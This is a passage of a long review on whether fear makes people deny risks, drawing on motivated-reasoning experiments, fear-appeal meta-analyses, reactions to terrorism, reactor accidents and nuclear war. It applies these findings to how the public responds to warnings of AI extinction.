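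Kunda (1987) had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and the difference among women disappeared when the article described the health risks as mild. If the women who consumed a lot were less convinced only because they already expected caffeine to be harmless, men who consumed a lot should have been more sceptical too.

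Women who drank coffee had some evidence that the men lacked, since many had drunk it for years without getting ill. They may also have read more carefully because more was at stake. Kunda (1990), reviewing research on motivated reasoning, argues that people who want to be accurate put in more effort and attend more closely to relevant information. If the article was weak, careful readers should have found it less convincing, even if they had no wish to disbelieve it.

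Liberman and Chaiken (1992) had women read a message linking caffeine to breast disease. The coffee drinkers and non-drinkers they compared had held similar beliefs about the danger beforehand, so earlier beliefs can't easily explain why the two groups reacted differently. After reading the message, coffee drinkers were less likely than non-drinkers to believe that caffeine caused the disease, and they were more critical of the threatening parts. They did not seem to avoid those parts, which supports biased reasoning rather than a refusal to think about the danger. However, a more threatening version of the message did not widen the gap between the groups, which weakens the case that fear caused it.

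The most serious real-world case is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show for certain whether they have. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk took the test. Those who hadn't taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease.

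Many of these people had known about the risk for years, so closer scrutiny of surprising news is a poor explanation for their optimism. They did have other reasons for hope, since someone who reaches 50 without symptoms is less likely than before to have inherited the disease. Refusing a test doesn't prove disbelief either, because people may reasonably not want to know about a disease they can't cure. Engelmann and colleagues point out that nobody varied these people's motives for optimism, so the study can't establish that they were optimistic to avoid anxiety.

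The health studies are therefore weaker evidence for the denial claim than the shock and loss experiments, although they concern outcomes people have much more reason to fear.

### Why fear can raise some estimates and lower others

Fear raised people's estimates of risk in the experiments on mood and terrorism, but in the experiments on shocks and losses, people were less inclined to believe that a pattern had appeared when it was linked to a threat. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed in several ways.

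The simplest explanation is that fear from an unrelated source makes the world look dangerous, while fear of a particular outcome gives people a reason to doubt that it will happen. Someone made gloomy by a story about a death from leukaemia gets little relief from deciding that house fires are rare, but a participant waiting for a shock does get relief from deciding that she saw the safe pattern.

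The terrorism experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because participants' estimates of the danger from terrorism rose after they dwelt on what frightened them about it. Dwelling on a danger may remind people of reasons to expect it, and this could outweigh any wish to disbelieve. A proper test would compare people expecting a shock tied to one of the patterns with people expecting a shock unrelated to either. Engelmann and colleagues compared threats with no threat, so their results can't settle whether the explanation is right.

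People may also judge dangers to themselves differently from dangers to society. Slovic and colleagues note that most people think they are better drivers than average, more likely than average to live past 80, and less likely to be harmed by the products they use. The psychologists attribute this optimism to experience rather than fear, since even bad drivers complete most trips safely and hear about accidents happening to other people. They also found that opponents of nuclear power expected a catastrophe within their lifetime.

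Jemmott and his colleagues tested part of this explanation by randomly choosing which participants would believe they had the deficiency. But they compared harm to oneself with harm to other people, not with a disaster that would affect everyone. Engelmann and colleagues cite a COVID-19 study in which people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop played down the risk to others rather than to themselves, perhaps to feel less guilty about going.

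The clarity of the evidence is the best-tested difference. Unclear evidence increased wishful thinking in every experiment that varied clarity directly. But clarity alone can't explain why fear sometimes raises estimates of risk. People judging the risk of terrorism in late 2001 also had unclear evidence, and fear made them more pessimistic. Unclear evidence seems to allow bias without determining its direction.

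People may respond differently to a danger when they can do something about it. Participants in the shock experiment could not prevent the shock, so changing their belief was the only way to feel better. Frightened people in the terrorism experiment could plan precautions, and planned more than angry people did. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether wishful thinking falls when people can pay to prevent the outcome, but did not test this themselves. Research on persuasion has studied the question more directly by comparing frightening messages that do and don't offer an effective response.

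### How AI extinction compares

The table compares AI extinction with the two kinds of experiment on each difference.

| | Shocks and losses | Terrorism in 2001 | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the fear | The outcome people are judging | The danger people are judging | The outcome people are judging, if they are afraid at all |
| Who would be harmed | The participant | The participant or other Americans | Everyone |
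| Evidence | A pattern that is hard to make out | Recent attacks and news reports | Disputed arguments and forecasts |
| What a person can do | Nothing | Take precautions | Very little alone |
| Effect of fear on belief | Lower | Higher | Unknown |

As in the shock and loss experiments, the evidence about AI extinction is hard to interpret and one person can do very little about the outcome. Both features make it somewhat plausible that people deny the risk because it frightens them. Someone who hears two experts disagree about extinction can choose to believe the reassuring one, much as a participant can choose the safe reading of a faint, tilted pattern. The comparison is loose, because anyone could check the pattern's tilt by looking at it for longer, and nobody can settle the argument about AI that way.

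If unclear evidence makes denial easier, denial of AI extinction should decrease as the evidence becomes clearer. But unbiased people would also respond to clearer evidence, so a change of mind like Bengio's could happen with or without bias.

The risks in the health studies are less like AI extinction than they first appear. A man at risk of Huntington's disease knows that the disease exists but can hope he hasn't inherited it. Nobody can hope to be an exception to human extinction, so people who want to avoid the thought have to doubt the whole scenario. That may be harder than doubting one test result, or it may be easier if they know many others who doubt the scenario too.

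Other people's doubts can reassure someone even if she isn't trying to deny a threat. In *Coping With Health Threat*, students who had tested positive for an enzyme deficiency sat with someone secretly working for the researchers. When this person played down the deficiency, the students became less concerned. Their plans depended instead on whether the other person had also tested positive, because that changed how common they thought the deficiency was. Someone whose friends all laugh at AI extinction may likewise feel calm because of their reaction, rather than because she has suppressed a fear.

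The timing also differs, since participants learned within eight seconds whether they would get a shock, whereas AI extinction might be years or decades away. A distant threat may cause too little anxiety to make denial worthwhile, but it also gives people much longer to build up a comforting belief. Engelmann and colleagues list the length of the wait as a question for future experiments.

A 50-fold increase in the loss made no reliable difference to denial, although the original model predicts that worse outcomes produce more of it. Under that model, extinction should produce far more denial than the loss of £5. The sums were too small to show what effect the fear of death would have.

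An effect of this size would also not explain why some people put the chance of AI extinction close to zero. If half the patterns in the second experiment were dangerous, wishful thinking of 16.5 points means that participants reported a dangerous one about 42 percent of the time instead of 50 (50 − 16.5 ÷ 2). If we treat these answers as probabilities, participants' odds of danger fell from 1 to about 0.72. The same change in odds would lower a 10 percent estimate of AI extinction to about 7 percent.

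A small shift can still matter to someone who is undecided. Many participants could barely see which way a patch tilted, so a slight preference for safety was enough to change their answer. Similarly, someone unsure whether AI extinction deserves any attention might dismiss it because of a slight wish for it to be false. A few participants chose the safe pattern almost every time, and an average does not describe people like them well.

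## Experiments with frightening messages

Someone waiting for an electric shock that she can't prevent can feel better only by changing what she believes. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung can also stop smoking. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether frightened people change their beliefs or their behavior, mostly to improve health campaigns. Their experiments use fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to persuade people to act against it.

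Researchers randomly assign people to receive a more frightening version of a message, a less frightening version or no message, and then compare the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A text on breast cancer might say that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, and the more frightening version might add "You also run that risk!" Other messages make the harm itself sound worse. Many also recommend an action and say that it works or is easy. Efficacy is the belief that a protective action exists, works and is within one's power.

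Researchers usually report the result as

d = (average of the frightening group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

A positive d means the frightening message moved people in the direction it recommended, and a negative d means it moved them the other way. Reviewers in this field convert between d and odds with the formula odds ratio = e^(1.81 × d). If 20 in 100 people would get vaccinated after a mild message, a d of 0.3 implies about 30 would do so after a frightening one.

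### When fear should lead to denial

According to the oldest theory, moderate fear persuades best, because people avoid or disparage a message that frightens them too much. In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed that people respond to frightening messages in two ways, by controlling the danger and by controlling their own fear, but he couldn't specify when each happens. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, predicts that people who feel seriously threatened will control the danger if they believe they can do something effective about it, and will otherwise control their fear, for example by denying the threat. This gives the selective version of the denial claim a definite prediction to test.

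Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, set out the model in steps:

1. The listener judges the threat. If it seems trivial or improbable, she ignores the message.
2. If it seems serious and likely to affect her, she becomes afraid and asks herself whether the recommended action works and whether she could manage it.
3. If she thinks it works and she can do it, she controls the danger by following the advice.
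4. If she doubts either, she controls her fear. She may deny the threat ("I won't get skin cancer"), refuse to think about it, or dismiss the message as an attempt to manipulate her.

Allen and Witte describe the relation between threat and efficacy as multiplicative. A simple version is

acceptance = a + b × T + c × E + m × (T × E),

where T is how threatening the message seems and E is efficacy. One more unit of threat changes acceptance by b + m × E. To use invented numbers, if b is −2 and m is 1, extra threat lowers acceptance by 2 points when efficacy is 0, makes no difference when efficacy is 2, and raises acceptance by 3 points when efficacy is 5. In a weaker version of the theory, b isn't negative, so frightening people who can't protect themselves achieves little but does no harm.

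### Persuasion and resistance together

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) tested these ideas by averaging the results of more than 100 articles. Stronger appeals produced slightly more acceptance of the advice, with correlations of 0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. They also produced more defensive responses, with a correlation of 0.20. People who responded more defensively tended to accept the advice less, with a correlation of −0.18.

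This is the best support for the selective version in research on fear appeals, since it suggests that a message can persuade an audience on average while some members resist it. But "defensive responses" include avoidance and resentment as well as denial. Someone who changes the channel to avoid an anti-smoking advertisement may still believe what it says. The effects are also small. Message strength accounted for 4 percent of the variation in defensiveness. Lower efficacy went with more defensiveness, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only −0.11, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation.

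In the same review, messages that stressed how bad the harm was made people rate it as more severe (0.44), and messages that stressed personal risk made people feel more at risk (0.30). These judgements are closer to belief than attitudes or intentions are, and they moved in the opposite direction to what the general version of the denial claim predicts. But the frightening messages also made more alarming claims, so people may have believed them without fear playing any part.

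Witte's model also predicts that efficacy changes the effect of threat. In the review, more threat and more efficacy each made messages more persuasive, but Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between them and say that nothing can be concluded from its absence. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* does report that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness, though that could happen without any interaction. If fear adds 4 points of defensiveness and low efficacy adds 2, people with both will have the highest score, even though neither changes the effect of the other.

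### Why two reviews disagree

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blamed the confusion on poor methods. One of them explained in a popular account on the website Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviewers had not been strict enough about which studies they included. Their own review accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Such an experiment needs at least four groups to show the effect of extra threat at both low and high efficacy.

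Only six studies qualified. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, included far more studies. They required an experiment with a frightening message, a comparison group that got a milder message or none, and a measure of attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Of the 430 articles they considered, 127 qualified, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was 0.29 overall, 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and 0.21 for those without one. In the vaccination example, the figure would rise from 20 people in 100 to about 35 with the statement and about 27 without it.

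They found no type of message, recommended action or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), although only 21 samples allowed that comparison and the margin of error was wide. Some individual experiments did backfire, including a 1995 study by Witte and a colleague (d = −0.32), even though its message included an efficacy statement.

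Dolores Albarracín, one of the reviewers, calls the effect small in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) and says that fear appeals are no panacea. She also says that they more than double the probability of change, which overstates the effect. By the review's own conversion formula, an effect size of d = 0.29 multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7, and the probability by less.

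Both reviews found that frightening messages work better when people believe they can protect themselves. They disagree about what happens when people don't believe this, and much of the disagreement comes from messages that don't mention efficacy. According to Witte's own model, people who get no information about efficacy rely on what they already believe. A smoker, for example, already knows that quitting would protect her lungs. The average of 0.21 therefore includes many people who knew what to do, and it doesn't measure how people react when they think nothing will help. Peters and his colleagues chose experiments that deliberately varied efficacy, but six studies are too few for a precise answer.

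The outcomes differ as well. Saying that one intends to exercise is easier than exercising, and Tannenbaum and colleagues counted both intentions and behavior. They also mostly compared messages from different experiments, which may have differed in ways other than efficacy. Single experiments that varied efficacy have conflicting results too. In one from 2009, a more threatening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a 1987 experiment with messages urging women to exercise, the threat had its largest effect when the message did not mention efficacy (1.42) and almost none when the message assured women that they could manage the exercise (−0.11). Each of the 1987 comparisons involved only 40 women, so the figures are rough.

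The argument continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the evidence did not support positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

In a later review, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) dealt with part of the problem by separating messages that cast doubt on the recommended action from messages that said nothing about it. They searched for studies up to September 2019 and kept those that measured intentions or behaviour. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, the average effect was 0.31.

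| What the frightening message said about the action | Comparisons | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| It works poorly or not at all | 17 | 0.23 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 |

Only saying that the action works had a statistically reliable benefit. Across 19 comparisons in which researchers varied efficacy within frightening messages, higher efficacy had an effect of 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and his colleagues found.

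Frightening messages that cast doubt on their own advice still worked better than milder messages or none, which is evidence against the stronger form of Witte's theory. The evidence is limited because few studies tested such messages and the doubts were often mild. One message warned that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom, but readers could still avoid the danger in other ways. Researchers have almost never frightened people and then told them that nothing would help. Bigsby and Albarracín think this is probably because lowering people's confidence in protection seems unethical.

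### Messages that mention death

Terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues applied to extinction messages, also predicts that messages mentioning death will work badly at first and better after a delay. According to the theory, people who have just been reminded of death argue against the message to avoid thinking about dying, but later they turn to long-term goals such as a healthy life.

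Tannenbaum and colleagues could test this because 89 of their 248 samples received a message that mentioned death. They concluded that the prediction had failed, because the effects at different delays were too uncertain to tell apart. The averages were still in the predicted direction. Messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks, while messages that did not mention death had a same-day effect of 0.34.

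Mentioning death may make people resist a message at first, but the messages came from different experiments and also differed in other ways. Even on the same day, the messages that mentioned death persuaded people on average.

Only one category had an average effect below zero. It contains 18 samples in which a message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average was −0.11, with a margin of error from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero or positive. If the true effect is negative, it lends some support to the idea, suggested by Bengio's essay, that AI researchers are especially prone to deny the risk.

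### Following advice and believing a warning

Most of these averages combine measures of what people did, what they meant to do and how they felt about the advice, not whether they believed in the threat.

This weakens the case for denial even in the studies that fit Witte's model best. Suppose people act whenever

p × r × H > C,

where p is the probability of the harm, H is how bad it is, r is the share of the danger that the action removes, and C is the cost of acting. Let H be 1,000 and C be 60. If the action removes half the danger, it is worth 50 when p is 0.1 and 100 when p is 0.2, so a message that doubles p persuades people to act. If the action removes only 1 percent of the danger, it is worth 1 or 2, and nobody acts in either case. More threat then changes behaviour only when efficacy is high, which is the result Peters and his colleagues reported, and yet everyone has believed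 the message completely. To show denial, an experiment would have to find that p itself fell.

Most experiments didn't test whether fear caused the messages' effects. *Appealing to Fear* had measurements of how afraid people were for only 71 of its 248 samples. In those samples the messages frightened people, with an average difference of 1.00, but they may also have caused disgust or anger.

The experiments also differ from AI extinction in what people would have to deny. About 80 percent of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health, where people can hope to be spared without doubting that the danger exists, as they can with Huntington's disease. Environmental messages are a little closer to AI extinction, because they often concern dangers that no one can remove alone. Their average effect in that review was only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. *Appealing to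 Fear*, which also counted attitudes, found an average of 0.24 for environmental and social topics. Neither average is negative, but a message can fail to get people to recycle without making them doubt that the climate is warming.

### A warning that offers little to do

People who warn of AI extinction usually ask the listener to sign a petition, write to a politician or support a treaty. She may find these easy and still think that none of them will make a difference. In Witte's terms, she has high confidence in herself but low confidence in the action, and Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that confidence in the action is what matters.

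The model predicts that people who take the danger seriously will become afraid and then deny it, avoid the subject or turn against whoever warned them, while people who think the danger is improbable will ignore the warning. If the model is right, the ridicule that PauseAI reports isn't denial when it comes from people who never took the danger seriously, and offering them something to do won't change their minds.

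The model also implies that people with some power over AI, such as legislators, should deny the risk less than equally frightened people with none. But a survey that found this pattern would be hard to interpret, because people who already believe in the danger look for ways to influence it.

A better experiment could use four versions of the same warning, either calm or frightening, and either with or without an action that experts expect to work. Participants would then estimate the chance of extinction, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. Without that assumption, even an unbiased reader might give a lower number after hearing about an effective treaty, because the treaty would lower the real risk.

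With invented numbers, the result that Witte's model leads one to expect might look like this:

| Average estimate of the chance of extinction | No effective action | Effective action |
|---|---|---|
| Calm warning | 10 percent | 11 percent |
| Frightening warning | 7 percent | 13 percent |

The 3-point drop in the first column would be evidence of denial. The calm versions are necessary because a detailed treaty proposal may make the danger more credible by showing that serious people are working on it. In the example, this effect explains the rise from 10 to 11 percent among calm readers, who have no fear to control. Without the calm groups, a researcher would see only the rise from 7 to 13 percent and might attribute all of it to relief from fear.

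## How people respond to real disasters and to the threat of them

After an attack or a reactor accident, many people go out of their way to avoid even a small risk of a repeat. Yet people who live on an earthquake fault or below a large dam often seem unconcerned. AI extinction resembles the threat of an earthquake or a dam failure, because it would be worse than any disaster in history but nobody has experienced anything like it.

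### Avoiding planes and trains

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners, killing about 3,000 people. Americans then flew less. Airline passenger miles were down 20 percent in October, 17 percent in November and 12 percent in December, compared with the same months of 2000. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2006) estimated how many people died because they drove instead.

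He compared the number of fatal road crashes in each of the next 12 months with the average for that month in 1996 to 2000. Crashes had already been running at about nine a month above that average before the attacks, so he subtracted those too:

extra deaths = 1.06 × sum over 12 months of (fatal crashes − five-year average − 9).

After the September 11 attacks, there were an estimated 317 extra fatal crashes in the rest of 2001 and 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002. At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that gives about 1,595 deaths, six times the 256 people who died aboard the planes. Driving increased most on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, and the extra driving and extra crashes both ended after about a year.

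Other researchers disputed the explanation, as Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) recount in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Su and colleagues (2009) pointed out that Americans drive about 2.9 percent more every year, roughly the same as the increase after the attacks. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for drink- and drug-driving had also risen, and they attributed it to stress. Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with figures for each state, in which deaths had risen where driving had risen, whether or not the state was near New York. Driving had risen most in states with more highways and cars per person.

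Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for time trends, weather and road conditions and still found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001. The attacks therefore probably led to more road deaths, although the total is uncertain. It is harder to say how much of the increase was due to fear. New security checks had also made flying slower, and *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* objects that national totals can't show whether the people who stopped flying were the ones who drove more.

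Reactions to later attacks depended on how else people could travel. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and his colleagues found 7.1 percent fewer Underground journeys than expected from past trends, and 10.6 percent more bicycle journeys. Cycling in London killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the Underground, and in the second half of the year 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed, while car casualties did not rise.

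None of these travellers seem to have protected themselves from fear by deciding the danger was over. But people can avoid a plane without believing it will crash. According to Gigerenzer, driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as one nonstop flight, so a 600-mile drive is about as dangerous as 50 flights. Someone who drove 600 miles instead of flying, to be safe, must either have thought flying had become more than 50 times as dangerous or have been avoiding a kind of death she dreaded without comparing the odds. Probability neglect would lead to the second, but travel statistics can't show which explanation is right.

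### Opinion after reactor accidents

Pollsters asked about beliefs more directly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points. The gap was one point shortly afterward and had recovered to 12 points by January 1980.

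In one national poll, 41 percent of people were "deeply disturbed" by the accident. Yet the share who called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe was 67 percent the following week, compared with 64 percent the previous October. On the whole, people frightened by the news did not much change their view of how safe reactors were. Even so, 52 percent of people in the Washington area thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. *The Accident Heard Around the World*, published in Resources, reports that only 13 percent of people in France thought their country was immune from a similar accident.

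The 1986 Chernobyl explosion had a clearer effect on belief. Researchers had happened to survey a sample of Dutch citizens two months earlier, and they questioned the same people three more times afterwards. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports that the respondents judged a catastrophe at a Dutch plant far more probable after the accident than before. Their attitudes toward nuclear energy became more hostile, softened within six months, and by the end of 1987 were more hostile than in any earlier survey.

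This is better evidence for the risk-research objection than the nuclear ratings, because it concerns probability. A frightening event made people think a similar one was more likely in their own country. But the event was also evidence about how likely such accidents are. An engineer might have revised the odds only slightly, because the Dutch had no reactors of the Soviet design. Someone who had believed assurances that reactors never explode had good reason to revise them a lot, even without feeling afraid.

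The effect of the Fukushima accident in March 2011 on support for nuclear power varied by country. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* reports that global support fell from 54 to 38 percent. In Britain, support was back to its old level within a year, according to HuffPost's *After Fukushima Public Opinion is Still Unclear on Nuclear Power*. In Japan, Pew Research Center (2012) found that the share of people who wanted less nuclear power rose from 44 percent soon after the accident to 70 percent a year later, even though fears about radiation exposure eased somewhat. This suggests that fear alone did not drive the opposition.

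A majority of Japanese did not favour restarting the country's reactors until 12 years after the Fukushima accident. An Asahi Shimbun poll in February 2023 found 51 percent in favour and 42 percent opposed, and World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* gives rising energy costs as one reason. Opposition in Asahi's poll had fallen to 35 percent by February 2026, according to Sputnik's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). People may have come to think another accident less likely, or they may simply have wanted cheaper electricity.

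### Living with a danger that hasn't struck

Slovic and his colleagues knew that people don't worry about every potential catastrophe. They were puzzled that communities on earthquake faults or below great dams show little concern. People rated dams as dreaded but well known, so the calm of those who live below them needs some explanation.

The geographer Robert Kates based *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962) on interviews with people who lived where rivers flooded. Some denied that another flood could happen. Others thought new dams would contain it, or blamed the last flood on a freak combination of circumstances. Kates stressed their reliance on experience, although these answers look like denial. People expected future floods to be like the ones they had seen, and those who had seen none found it hard to imagine any.

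Experience can mislead people about a risk even when they have no wish to deny it. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of staying dry for 20 years. A family that goes 20 years without a flood has therefore learned very little about whether its annual risk is 1 percent or zero, though it may feel that it has learned a lot.

Self-selection can also make a community look complacent. If the 30 most worried families out of 100 sell their homes, average worry falls although nobody has changed their mind. Others who know the risk may stay because the land is cheap or close to work, and they may seem unconcerned when they have decided that these benefits are worth the risk.

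*Date with an Earthquake* (Lehman and Taylor, 1987) compared California students whose dormitories were likely to withstand an earthquake with students whose dormitories were not. Those in the unsafe buildings were more inclined to play down the danger and to doubt the experts' predictions. Both groups lived in the same city, so a lack of experience with earthquakes can't easily explain the difference, and a dormitory room offers few benefits that would make up for the risk of collapse. Students who worried about earthquakes may have avoided the unsafe buildings, but the study is still some of the best evidence from everyday life that people disbelieve a danger more when it threatens them more.

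The attitudes of people who live beside nuclear power stations are harder to interpret. In *From the Familiar to the Extraordinary*, Parkhill and colleagues (2010) interviewed residents near two British stations. Most had come to see the station as an ordinary part of the place, though news of an accident elsewhere or an unexplained noise could make it seem threatening again. Familiarity would explain this pattern well, since people who see a reactor every day without incident have little to prompt them to think about it. Denial would also explain why the fear returned when something broke the routine. Residents would also be calmer if they had jobs at the station, or if people who couldn't bear to live there had already left.

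People are less relaxed about a nuclear power station that hasn't been built yet. In Gallup's (2026) survey of Americans, 53 percent opposed building one in their area and 45 percent were in favour. This could be because people have no need to deny the danger until they are trying to live comfortably beside a reactor, or because they haven't had a chance to get used to it.

### What people thought about nuclear war

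Nuclear war is the closest precedent for AI extinction. It is a man-made danger that could end civilisation, it has never happened on that scale, and an ordinary person can do very little to prevent it. In the 1980s, psychologists who worried about nuclear war complained, much as AI campaigners do now, that the public seemed strangely calm. They described this as denial, suppressed fear or numbing.

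The social psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. She separated what people believed from what they felt and what they did.

People imagined that a nuclear war would bring complete destruction, though they described ruined buildings more than human suffering. About 70 percent rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

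Americans disagreed about how likely nuclear war was. Roughly a quarter thought it very unlikely in the next ten years, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely, while the rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. When researchers asked how likely it was in people's lifetimes, the average estimate was one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago.

The two time periods are consistent with each other. If the chance of war is the same every year, h, and people expect to live another 40 years, a lifetime chance of one in three means

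1 − (1 − h)⁴⁰ = 1/3, so h ≈ 0.01.

A chance of 1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent over a decade, which a reasonable person could call "fairly unlikely". But people who believed they had a one in three chance of living to see a nuclear war also expected to die in it, which is hardly reassuring. If they were trying to protect themselves from a frightening thought by disbelieving it, they had little success.

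People nevertheless worried little about nuclear war. When a researcher asked what emotions it brought to mind, most said fear, terror or sadness, but they seldom thought about it. Some 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, yet most people wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organisations to bring one about. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend of hers with cancer, who has a one in three chance of dying of it, believes she can't change the odds, and carries on with her life. Some people call the friend brave, while others say she is in denial.

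One survey grouped people by their general attitude to nuclear war. The table lists four of these groups. It also includes survivalists, described in other studies, who build shelters and store food.

| Group | What they believed about nuclear war | How worried they were |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticists | Human goodness will prevent it | Little |
| Hedonists | Highly probable, so enjoy life now | Moderately |
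| Altruistic fatalists | Quite possible, and nobody can prevent it | Little |
| Deterrentists | Moderately probable | Somewhat |
| Survivalists | Fairly probable and not preventable, but survivable | Not worried |

A fifth group in the survey, people who favoured disarmament, thought and worried about it most.

The romanticists are the group most likely to have been in denial, since they held a comforting belief and were not anxious, but they may simply have been optimists. The fatalists are more informative. They saw a serious threat and no way to prevent it, conditions under which Witte's model predicts denial or avoidance. Yet they felt little fear without denying the threat. Fiske describes the survey's evidence as preliminary, so it supports only tentative conclusions.

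The belief that action can make a difference does seem to explain who took action. Antinuclear activists believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war, although they did not expect to survive one. They also thought about the subject far more often than other people, for several minutes a day. It is unclear whether they considered nuclear war more likely than other people did, because the results of the few studies on this conflict.

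### *The Day After*

In November 1983, the ABC television network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Dozens of researchers studied its effects, and their work is the closest thing to a field experiment on frightening people about the end of civilisation.

Viewers found the film disturbing and depressing. Afterwards, people had bleaker expectations about food, medical care and their own survival, and some worried more. For a few weeks, even people who hadn't watched it thought about nuclear war more often, because the news covered the film heavily. But repeated studies found no effect on people's preferences about arms control or on how likely they thought a nuclear war was.

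Trippenbach and colleagues claim that people dismiss messages about extinction, but they treat the film *The Day After* as an exception because it moved public opinion. According to Fiske's review, the film changed people's mental pictures and emotions but not their views on policy. On average, it also didn't change how likely people thought nuclear war was, which matters more for the denial claim. Because the film made nuclear war more frightening, it should have made war seem less likely if people generally reject frightening ideas, or more likely if fear raises belief. The film is therefore evidence that fear of nuclear war and belief that it is likely can vary independently.

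This evidence has some weaknesses. People chose whether to watch. Most had already thought about nuclear war for decades, so their estimates may have been hard to shift. A few viewers may also have become more hopeful while others became less hopeful. AI extinction is a newer idea to most people, so their views on it may be less settled.

Fiske thought that psychologists had misread the public. People who are worried about something tend to overestimate how many others share their worry, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A psychologist who worries about nuclear war may assume that everybody else feels the same urgency and has suppressed it, when most people have never felt it. She also argued that it was not irrational for people to stay calm because they thought their efforts would make no difference. Her later article, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), repeats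 the warning to psychologists who campaign on the issue, and it applies equally well to people who campaign on AI.

### Feelings that shut down and feelings that never grow

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the best-known account of the public's calm about nuclear war. For *Death in Life* (1968), he interviewed survivors of Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they knew that people were dying around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing and saw it as a way of surviving an experience that would otherwise have overwhelmed them. He later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear war numb themselves in a similar way. Some campaigners accepted this idea. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that activists who describe the horrors of nuclear war have numbed many people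 and should appeal to more positive emotions.

In both Lifton's theory and the denial claim, people shut out something they can't bear. But in Lifton's theory they lose the feeling rather than the belief, so a numb person could still put the chance of nuclear war at one in three, as many Americans did.

Numbing is harder to attribute to the American public than to the survivors, who had seen the bodies. Most Americans had seen photographs and imagined the rest in rather abstract terms. Some therapists reported deep fears of nuclear war in their patients, but Fiske points out that people who see a therapist, particularly one known for peace activism, may not be typical. Members of the public who felt little about nuclear war may have numbed their feelings, or they may never have had strong ones.

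Slovic's later work supports the second possibility. In *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007), he uses "psychic numbing" in a different sense from Lifton, to mean that feeling fails to grow with the number of lives at stake. One death can be devastating, but 88 deaths hardly feel worse than 87. In one experiment he describes, people gave about twice as much money to help a single named girl in Mali as to help millions of hungry Africans described in statistics. This can happen even when people aren't protecting themselves from anything. It could be a basic limitation of feeling, just as a candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one.

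A simple formula for the feeling that a disaster produces is

feeling = N^α,

where N is the number of deaths and α is 1 if feeling keeps pace with the deaths and less than 1 if it doesn't. Suppose α is 0.5. A disaster that kills 8 billion people then has 800,000 times as many deaths as one that kills 10,000, but it feels only about 900 times as bad. In practice people may feel even less, because the death of everyone is so hard to picture.

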